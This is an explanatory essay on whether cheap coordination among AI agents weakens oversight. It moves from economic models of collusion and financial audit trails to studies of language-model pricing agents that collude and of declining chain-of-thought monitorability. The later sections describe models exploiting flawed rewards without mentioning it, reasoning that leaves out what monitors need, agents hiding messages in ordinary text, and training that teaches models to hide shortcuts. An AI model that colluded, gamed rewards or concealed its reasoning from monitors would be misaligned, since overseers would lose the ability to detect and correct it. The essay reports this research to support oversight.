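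*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) models what a principal loses when agents collude. In the model, a government decides how much of a public good to provide for two people. Each person's valuation of the good is either high or low, and only that person knows which. If the valuations tend to match and the two people can't collude, the government can compare their reports, provide the efficient amount and leave neither any profit from private information. If they can collude and the tendency to match is weak, the government provides too little unless both valuations are high, and people with high valuations keep some of that profit.

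How much the government loses from collusion depends on what the two people know about each other. If neither knows more about the other than the government does, it loses nothing. If their valuations almost always match, it loses almost nothing, because it can undermine their agreement by refusing to provide anything when their reports differ. Honest people rarely suffer from this rule because they rarely disagree. Between these extremes, collusion does harm. However, the government probably couldn't have obtained some of what it loses in practice, since the taxes and rewards needed to make lying unprofitable become enormous when the correlation between valuations is weak.

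### When coordination helps the principal

Subordinates who coordinate can also make each other work harder. Suppose two mechanics each repair a machine. A repair succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the mechanic works carefully and 50 per cent otherwise, and taking care costs the mechanic the equivalent of $30. The firm can see whether the machines run but not how carefully the mechanics work, and it pays each mechanic a bonus if both machines run.

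If the mechanics can't observe each other, each assumes that the other will take care. Taking care then raises a mechanic's chance of the bonus from 40 to 64 per cent. The bonus has to be at least $125 to make the extra effort worthwhile, and the firm pays each mechanic $80 on average. If they can observe each other, they can agree that each will take care only if the other does. Taking care together raises their chance from 25 to 64 per cent, so a bonus of $77 is enough. The average payment falls to about $49 because the mechanics do the monitoring that the firm couldn't.

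Itoh (1990), in *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing*, proved more general results of this kind. If workers can monitor each other's effort perfectly and make agreements that depend on it, the principal can get the same effort at a lower cost. This holds, for example, when the workers don't affect each other's output and chance affects each of them independently, or when sufficiently similar workers produce something together. Holmström and Milgrom (1990), in *Regulating trade among agents*, also showed that a principal can gain from such agreements. But if workers can't observe each other's effort, Itoh found that agreements to share pay as insurance never help the principal, because workers who give away part of every bonus have less reason to earn one.

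Tirole's result is so different partly because of what the principal pays for. The firm pays the mechanics for running machines, which they can't fake, whereas Tirole's principal pays the worker according to the inspector's report. Observation alone can't explain the difference, because the inspector also sees the worker's output. So coordination can help a principal if subordinates can observe each other's work and the principal rewards results that they can't falsify. It is likely to do harm if the principal relies on their reports, or on differences between them, and they can agree on what to say.

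For AI agents, this suggests that a firm should welcome messages in which programming agents check each other's code, as long as the firm runs its own tests and the agents can't alter them. The same messages would be more worrying if the firm had only the agents' word that the code works.

### When headquarters should decide

In some cases, everyone exaggerates without any secret agreement. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When does coordination require centralization?*, compared two ways to run a firm with two divisions. Each division's decision has to suit local conditions and fit the other division's decision, as with the two maintenance budgets in the team example. But here each manager favours their own division too much, and neither can prove what their local conditions are. Under centralisation, the managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation,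 the managers talk to each other and then each makes their own decision.

The budget example shows why managers might mislead headquarters. Suppose each manager bears half the cost of unequal budgets and apart from that cares only about their own plant, while headquarters believes their reports and sets the budgets that are best for the firm. With k = 1, a manager whose plant needs 1.5 more than usual does best to claim 2, because headquarters will reduce the request to bring the budgets closer together. With k = 3, matching the budgets matters more, so headquarters reduces requests further and the manager claims 2.4. Headquarters would eventually learn to discount such claims, but it couldn't recover all the information that honest reports would contain.

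Alonso and colleagues found that a greater need for coordination makes communication worse with headquarters but better between the divisions. Roughly speaking, managers who badly need to match each other's decisions will do so anyway, and have less to gain from misleading each other. Decentralisation can therefore be better even when coordination is extremely important. Headquarters should make the decisions when the managers are biased enough towards their own divisions and the need for coordination is great enough. If one division has more private information and the managers' bias is small, it can be best to let that division decide for both.

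Managers still tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other. Alonso and colleagues note that headquarters can therefore know more about local conditions than either manager does, even though it observes nothing itself. This is encouraging for oversight, at least if a person at headquarters has time to take in the reports. If agents run the divisions and settle matters between themselves, the firm may make better decisions but lose the chance for someone at headquarters to compare both accounts.

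In this model, sending a message already takes no money or effort. Communication is limited because the receiver can't trust the sender, so making messages easier to send would not help. Access to the original evidence might help, because a manager will find it harder to exaggerate if headquarters can read the sensor data the manager is describing.

### Which assumptions fit AI agents?

These theories are about people and have rarely been applied to AI agents. One exception is *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025), which models a designer who can't see what each worker agent does and employs a supervisory agent to check. The supervisor learns more about the workers' performance if it puts more resources into checking, but it has its own interests and will check properly only if the designer rewards it for doing so. Ray concludes that the designer should respond to changing conditions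 by adjusting the number of agents, not their rewards, and that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. If so, using a small, cheap model to watch a firm's most capable agents may cost the firm more than it saves. But Ray's results are mathematical, and Ray says that the agents in the model are closer to those in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and penalties, than to a language model alone.

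The assumption of private information fits AI agents well, because agents on different jobs read different files and get different results from their tools. A firm can usually give an overseer the same files, which it can't do with an employee's memories. The overseer may therefore be uninformed mainly for lack of time to read the files. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this has the same result as lacking access, because a manager who hasn't read the evidence can't choose a better project.

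People who expect to meet again can cooperate without a contract, and regulators worry that pricing algorithms may do so too. Repeated contact can also help AI agents cooperate if they work together for long periods and can remember earlier dealings, or at least find records of them in shared files. But a firm can start a new copy of an agent for every job and erase what the old one remembered, which is much easier than moving civil servants between posts.

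The assumption that agents respond to wages is more doubtful. A language model has no obvious use for money, so the fines and bonuses in these examples would have to be rewards and penalties during training. Training happens before the model does the job, and a model that learned to report honestly under one set of penalties may not act as if they still apply in a new situation. Ray acknowledges that a focus on monetary incentives may not suit agents whose behaviour depends on other things.

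Side payments raise a similar problem, because agents usually have little to pay each other with and no court to enforce a secret promise. Laffont and Martimort assume that an imaginary third party enforces the deal. They treat this assumption as a substitute for repeated dealings and the resulting coalition as an upper limit on what agents can achieve together. Coalitions may get closer to that limit if agents have money of their own. Ray describes the Masumi network, a proposed blockchain system in which agents could register identities, set prices and pay each other in tokens. The network would also record a digital fingerprint of each output, so an auditor could check whether anyone had changed the output later but couldn't recover its contents from the fingerprint. Agents might also keep an agreement secret by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

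Promises and reputations also require a stable identity. An employee who breaks a promise is still there the next day, but a firm may run a thousand copies of an agent in the morning and replace them with a newer model in the afternoon. A registered account could provide some continuity, although the model using it may change.

The theories fit least well when the agents are copies of one model. Tirole's worker has to win over an inspector with separate interests, whereas two copies may already have the same inclinations. If training has made a model too ready to replace old pumps, a copy that reviews the order may approve it for the same reason that another copy proposed it. The copies don't need to exchange messages or favours, so a firm can't prevent this by restricting their channels. Instructing the reviewer to take a different role may not remove the shared inclination. Appointing a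 new copy every week wouldn't help either, since each one would have the same inclination. A model from another developer might not share it, although models trained on similar material may have some faults in common.

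## What happened to oversight when firms and markets coordinated more cheaply?

The argument that cheap coordination weakens oversight assumes that managers learn much of what they know from documents people write to work together. The history of office paperwork only partly supports this assumption. *Control through communication* (1989), by the management historian JoAnne Yates, showed that American managers introduced memos, files and regular reports as much to control their organisations as to coordinate them. The book covers 1850 to 1920 and draws mainly on the archives of the Illinois Central Railroad, the Scovill Manufacturing Company and DuPont (Spinuzzi 2023, *Reading :: Control through Communication*).

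An owner who could walk around a workshop needed few reports, but a railway's staff worked out of sight, over hundreds of miles. After two of its passenger trains collided in 1841, the Western Railroad in Massachusetts drew up clear lines of authority and required written orders and regular reports. Later, typewriters, carbon paper and vertical files made documents easier to produce, copy and find, so managers asked for more of them. Outside overseers also asked for reports, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 allowed a federal commission to demand them annually from railways.

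Overseers should still get the reports they demand for themselves when coordination is cheap. The history even supports the logging claim, since cheaper documents led to more oversight through paperwork. But a report written for control covers only the questions its designer thought of, so it is no substitute for unplanned remarks such as finance's question about repairing the pump.

### Firms with better networks

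*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction from Garicano's model that easier communication moves decisions up a hierarchy and easier access to knowledge moves them down. The paper combined a survey of manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries with a commercial database of the technology each firm had installed. The survey covered how much say plant managers had over investment, hiring, new products and sales, and how much production workers chose their own tasks and pace.

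Bloom and colleagues used data networks as their measure of communication technology. Their measure of information technology for plant managers was enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which gives decision makers data from across the company. For workers, it was software for designing and making parts. Both kinds of information technology were associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control. Data networks were associated with less autonomy for both workers and plant managers, and had no clear effect on spans of control.

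These are mostly correlations, and a firm that wants to centralise might install a network for that purpose. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for causes of adoption unrelated to a firm's own plans. Firms closer to the German birthplace of SAP, the first big ERP supplier, were more likely to use ERP. Telecommunications rules made networks more expensive in some countries, which mattered most in industries that depend on networks. Both methods supported the original findings, although distance from SAP's birthplace may also reflect differences in national management habits.

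If the same holds for AI agents, cheap communication will move more decisions to head office, which seems to help oversight. But head office may understand each decision less well when it makes more of them, and the survey measured only who decided. ERP could have the opposite effect, because it moves decisions away from head office but puts the data behind them in a system that head office can search.

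Large American firms also became flatter. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) found that more managers came to report directly to the chief executive and that fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. The data covered 300 large companies between 1986 and 1999, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*. Email spread during those years, but it was not the only possible cause. *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition* (Guadalupe and Wulf) used a trade liberalisation to show that foreign competition led firms to remove levels.

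People at the top of a flatter firm don't necessarily know less about it. Rajan and Wulf interpreted flattening as delegation, partly because division heads' pay rose as they moved closer to the chief executive. Wulf later took a different view in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), which presented evidence that flattened firms can have more control and decision-making at the top. An organisation chart evidently can't show whether flattening has moved decisions down or up.

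Studies of firms that adopted AI are newer and cover less of a firm's structure. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) found that American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s came to have a larger share of junior staff and a smaller share of middle managers. The AI they invested in mostly made predictions and didn't hold conversations, so the finding is only weak evidence about agents that coordinate with each other.

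*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) studied open-source programmers who received free access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They spent more of their effort on writing code and less on managing projects, and they worked alone more. Project management is where programmers explain to each other what needs doing and why, so Copilot reduced the discussion that outsiders could read, even though it sent no messages itself. The code remained public, and the study didn't test whether outsiders found the projects harder to follow.

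### The flash crash as a problem of reconstruction

None of these studies measured oversight directly. Financial markets offer a better test, because software replaced most of the talk between traders, and regulators then had to explain what the software had done. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of their losses within minutes.

The regulators' final account, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, begins with a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows an index of large American companies. The trader could have sold them in one block or managed the sale personally, but used an algorithm that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If high-speed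 traders then passed those contracts among themselves and doubled the volume, it would sell 3,600, even though there were no new buyers. Volume in effect served as a signal from the other traders that the market could absorb more. A person managing the sale would probably have stopped to ask why the price was collapsing.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had to work out what had happened. They published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, as CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) records. They therefore took nearly five months to explain an event that lasted less than an hour. For the first report alone, they analysed data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day and the best prices for over 7,800 securities on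 every exchange in every millisecond, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010).

The volume of data was only part of the difficulty. Exchanges kept separate audit trails, and Thomases, in *A Step in the Right Direction*, describes dozens of regulators sifting through records that didn't match and were sometimes wrong. SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) lists the gaps:

- Regulators could not in practice follow an order as brokers split it up, rerouted it and combined it with others across several markets.
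- The audit trails didn't identify the customer behind an order, or show that two sets of orders came from the same customer.
- Other sources covered completed trades but left out orders and quotes. Some of them also lacked the time of the trade.

In Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012), Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser, explained that the SEC could not watch the whole market on a big computer, though many people had assumed it could. He said more computing power would not have been enough: "Even with 100 supercomputers, it's still not going to help". The information regulators needed did not exist in any usable form, because nobody in the industry had needed it to trade.

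Data alone couldn't explain the traders' decisions either. The agencies' staff also interviewed market participants, according to the regulators' joint statement (CFTC, 2010). Their 2010 report was still incomplete, because it did not identify Navinder Sarao, a trader working from a house in London. In 2015, the United States charged him with manipulating E-mini futures by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. Prosecutors said this had contributed to the crash.

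### What the audit trail records

The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The crash strengthened the case for the proposal, but David Shillman, another SEC official, told Markets Media that staff had largely prepared it beforehand and that the timing was a coincidence. They were concerned more generally that trading had spread over many venues and no regulator could follow one participant through all of them.

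The consolidated audit trail links different firms' reports about the same order. Suppose a pension fund orders 1,000 shares, and its broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another. The second exchange fills 100, and the broker cancels the other 300. Each firm reports its own part with its own identifiers, and a central system joins the reports and gives the whole chain a single number. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators can use the trail to follow an order from its origin through routing and changes to its execution or cancellation, and to analyse one customer's trading across brokers.

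Three features limit what this restores. Firms don't have to report until 8 a.m. on the next trading day, because the SEC dropped its plan for real-time reports after the industry objected, so the trail can help explain a crash but not stop one. It covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would omit the sale that begins the official account of the flash crash. Firms' clocks also differ. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal that would require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two clocks could then be 100 milliseconds apart, long enough for trading software to react to an event many times. When two firms' orders arrive closer together than that, the firms' timestamps can't always show which came first.

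To stop harm as it happens, regulators relied on automatic checks instead. They introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, and they made brokers check orders for errors and financial limits before the orders reach an exchange. These checks are checkpoints like those in the pump example, but they don't require a person to understand the decision, and software can apply them fast enough to keep up with trading. A price limit is easy to write because everyone can agree on what a price is, but a similar limit on an agent's decision about whether to replace a pump would be much harder to write.

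### What the audit trail costs

The SEC adopted the rule for the consolidated audit trail in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, but the exchanges did not declare the system fully in operation until July 2024. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* puts the cost of building it at more than $500 million.

Running it also cost much more than the SEC had expected, largely because software sends so many messages. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, but the SEC reports 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. The agency had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. If records and events are comparable, the cost per million fell from an expected $3.80 to about $1.60, while the total more than quadrupled. Oversight became more expensive despite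 cheaper storage because traffic grew faster than the cost of recording it fell. The growth was clearest in options, where the number of quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The exchanges have since cut the budget to about $156 million for 2026, partly by recording or processing less. In March 2026, the SEC allowed them to delete data older than three years and take longer to process data, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, so a three-year limit would rule out some similar investigations.

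Privacy concerns led to other cuts. A database that links every order to a named person is attractive to hackers, and critics also object to the government having it. In January 2026, the SEC removed names, addresses and birth years from the audit trail. Regulators can still see that the same customer placed two orders, but they have to ask the brokers separately who the customer is, as they did before the trail existed.

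Who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail remains unsettled. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the original rule and run the trail itself with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

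For this money, regulators gained a more complete record of who did what than they had when traders dealt by telephone or on an exchange floor. So automation didn't permanently reduce what they could find out. But they went without that record for more than a decade after the crash, even though trading had already moved to machines. The trail still shows only actions, not the reasons for them. A firm that logged its own agents would avoid some of these difficulties, since it wouldn't have to reconcile the systems of competing exchanges or wait for a court to decide who pays.

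### High prices without a conversation

Human traders who want to keep prices high usually have to talk to each other, which can leave evidence. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market mostly avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. Investigators obtained recorded phone calls in which dealers pressed one another to follow the convention. A 1996 settlement required the dealers' association to build one of the first audit trails, which the consolidated trail later replaced.

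Pricing algorithms may not need the telephone calls to keep prices high. Suppose two pump suppliers each earn $100,000 a month when both charge a high price and $60,000 when both charge a competitive one. If one cuts its price, it earns $150,000 for a month, and the other responds by charging the competitive price for the next two months. The supplier that cut its price gains $50,000 and then loses $80,000, so it would have earned more by keeping its price high. Each supplier can learn this from the other's prices, which anyone can see, without exchanging any separate messages.

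Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs can learn such strategies by trial and error. Their programs knew nothing about the market at first and could not communicate except through prices. To measure the result, the researchers used

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN),

where π is the average profit, πN the profit under competition and πM the profit if the firms acted as a single monopoly. Zero means full competition and one means perfect collusion. With two firms, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9, and it was lower with more firms. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to high prices. This matters because high prices alone could have meant that the programs had simply failed to learn how to compete.

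The programs in the experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, which makes the result less alarming for real markets. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) offers some field evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

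Pricing agents built on language models don't need the long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own results and could leave notes for themselves, but they couldn't send each other messages. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences between instructions that a manager might consider harmless also affected prices. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents told that lower prices usually bring more sales.

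Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that language-model sellers in a simulated market colluded more when they could write to each other, and that some models were more prone to collude than others. Banning messages between competitors' agents is therefore still worthwhile, though it won't guarantee competition. These studies are all simulations, and real markets have more firms, more products and customers who bargain.

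Competition law has trouble with collusion that involves no communication because it is aimed at agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European Union law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices". Courts have long held that firms don't break these rules merely by watching each other's prices and responding independently. This is sensible, because a judge could hardly order a supplier to ignore what its competitors charge. When people collude, prosecutors look for a meeting, an email or a recorded call. If two agents arrive at high prices separately, there may be no such evidence, and the managers who deployed them may not know what the agents did.

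The law can do more when competitors share something besides public prices. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage over software that used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Such cases depend on a common supplier or shared confidential information, and the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment had neither.

*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain collusive properties, even if there was no agreement. Such a rule would be impractical for people, because nobody can examine a sales manager's strategy directly. But an investigator can test a program by entering a competitor's price cut and seeing whether the program punishes it. For that, a firm would have to keep the exact model, instructions and notes that its agent used at the time, which would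 take up very little space compared with records of 154 trillion market events.

The notes might also record the agents' reasons, which the stock market's audit trail lacks. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment wrote about wanting to avoid price wars, and the researchers showed that this concern helped keep prices high. An investigator who had only the prices would have had to guess at that concern. But an agent's notes are useful evidence of its reasons only as long as people can read them and they reflect what drives its decisions.

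## Are agents' messages and reasoning staying readable?

An agent can leave an investigator two kinds of text, its messages to other agents and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Suppose the maintenance agent works through vibration readings and repair records in its chain of thought, then writes to the finance agent, "Replace pump 4 within 30 days." The message shows what information the finance agent had when it released the money, and the chain of thought may show why the maintenance agent requested the replacement.

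Agents' messages and their reasoning can change independently. Agents could keep writing to each other in perfect English while the written reasoning behind their messages disappears, or develop a shorthand for messages while still reasoning in full sentences. Most of the recent evidence concerns reasoning, because AI developers read it to look for misconduct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

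### Why either text might drift

Every token takes time and money to produce, so developers have a reason to train models to write less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Another model then rated how complete and easy to follow GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps, so the reasoning was still mostly clear but had lost some content. Developers have the same reason to shorten agents' messages. The message "Same as pump 2" may be enough for a finance agent that remembers pump 2, but not for a manager who reads it a year later.

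Training that rewards only outcomes can also make reasoning less informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, the instructions set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while their reasoning still mainly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cases in which a model exploited the flawed reward. Nobody had trained the models to hide anything, but they could earn the reward without mentioning what it was for. Messages between agents could become less informative in the same way when training rewards a team only for good decisions.

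Finally, a model does some of its computation internally before it writes each word, and the more it can do this way, the less it has to write down. Agents can also exchange KV caches instead of written messages.

Unlike an agent's reasoning, its messages have to make sense to another agent, which helps keep them readable. Models learn mostly from human writing, so two agents already share a language, and an agent that invented its own abbreviations would confuse the other. To move away from that language, both would have to change together. Joint training could cause this, and agents might also develop their own conventions without training, over a long conversation or in a shared file.

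### Are messages drifting?

Joint training made chatbots' language drift from English in a well-known 2017 experiment at Facebook. Researchers built bots that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations and then practised on each other, with rewards that depended only on the deal. When both bots kept learning, their messages turned into repetitive strings of English words that people couldn't follow. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they stopped one bot from changing while the other learned, which kept the language close to English. Some newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm.

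Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, studied current language models but asked a different question. By structural drift they mean a change in how far each message in a conversation depends on the one before, for example because software has dropped or misrouted some information. Their main measure is

ε = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S),

where S′ is a reply, S is the replier's own previous message, A is the message it is replying to, and H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. Suppose finance's last message leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about its next one, and seeing what maintenance wrote in between reduces this to 1.5 bits. Then ε is 0.25, which means that maintenance's message accounts for a quarter of the uncertainty.

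Hafez and colleagues applied the measure to 2,171 conversations between people, 58 between a person and a model, and 8 between two models, each of 25 turns. In the conversations that involved models, replacing each message with one from another turn lowered ε by about 90 per cent, so the measure detects whether a reply belongs to the message before it. But they did not test whether people could follow the conversations, and ε can't measure this, because two agents that answered each other perfectly in a private code could also score well.

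The study also did not find that drift had occurred. Its logs contained no known faults, and Hafez and colleagues say they have not validated a detector. Its eight conversations of 25 turns were too few and too short to reveal a habit that develops over weeks of work.

There is little evidence that agents' messages are becoming less readable in deployed networks. The small model that Park and colleagues trained to work in teams still wrote in ordinary language. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 offers a much larger sample, but it can show only how readable messages were at that time. To detect a change in readability, somebody would have to collect messages from the same kind of work at intervals and ask people to explain them.

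### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

The evidence about reasoning is stronger, and it changed within six months. In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI judged that models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring yet. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its new model, reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Korbak said the trend was deeply worrying because such monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

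In OpenAI's tests, Astra did a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. The monitor's score combined the share of cases it flagged when the behavior had occurred with the share it cleared when the behavior hadn't, so it couldn't score well by flagging every case.

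Monitors shown only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, though not in every test. Monitors shown everything also generally did worse on Astra.

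Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that improvement came from quirks of the tests, but some was real. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted the models' answers. In the final answers it wrote for other people, Astra acknowledged this influence more often than Sol did. But its reasoning was less informative about the influence than Sol's, and tended to give a justification that seemed independent of the opinion. This is a reason not to assume that agents' messages will become less informative just because their reasoning does.

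OpenAI does not know why Astra has more control over its reasoning. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning to any significant extent. The increase coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that the model respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, but it has not said what the limit is.

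### How much can a model do without writing?

AISI tested Astra separately, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. The most striking result came from competition maths problems that models had to answer without written working. AISI estimated how long each problem would take a person, then found the length at which a model solves half of the problems. This was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

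*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks and reached a similar estimate, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Competition maths is a poor guide to office work, but a model that can solve half-hour problems without writing out its reasoning may well be able to decide whether to replace a pump that way too. An investigator would then have only the files the agent read, the actions it took and the messages it sent.

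AISI also found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models and uses unclear phrases more often, though people can still generally understand its reasoning. There were early signs that the reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a long task, which matters because most of agents' work takes many turns. Overseers outside OpenAI may have less to read, since they often depend on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

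AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it avoid detection. AISI did not test whether Astra actually avoids monitors, and it makes no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. If Astra can't do this, a task that requires written reasoning should leave traces that a monitor can find, and OpenAI suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But AISI's maths result implies that there are now many more such tasks than with the previous model. Tests for hidden reasoning can also miss forms that nobody thought to look for.

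The design of OpenAI's Astra model may make its reasoning harder to read. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes reports that part of the model is a "looped transformer". An ordinary transformer runs each layer once for each token it writes, while a looped one runs the same group of layers several times for each token, so more of the reasoning happens in numbers that people can't read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

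*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. According to the system card, changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computation and competitors may take the technique further.

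### Is this a general trend?

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

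*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some of the December figures. AISI now estimates that Astra can solve problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the earlier models it had tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not say how often models do this in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

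Other developers' results are more mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but described its reasoning as legible and informative. Anthropic's scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models. Some problems may also be older than they look. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody had noticed because the test didn't exist when Google released it. A missing test can't explain the jump in maths without written working, because AISI compared Astra and earlier models on the same measure.

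### What training can damage and repair

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training mistake that made one model's reasoning less informative. During a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

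In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Anyone who judged the model by how often it mentioned shortcuts would have thought it was improving. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts, so monitoring it would have revealed a good deal. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

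A firm could make the same mistake by penalising agents whenever a reviewer finds something alarming in their messages. The agents might then learn to stop mentioning problems instead of avoiding them.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought about the same pump, and one leads to the answer "repair". If the probability of "repair" is 80 per cent after that chain of thought and averages 30 per cent across all four, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four were empty, the two probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

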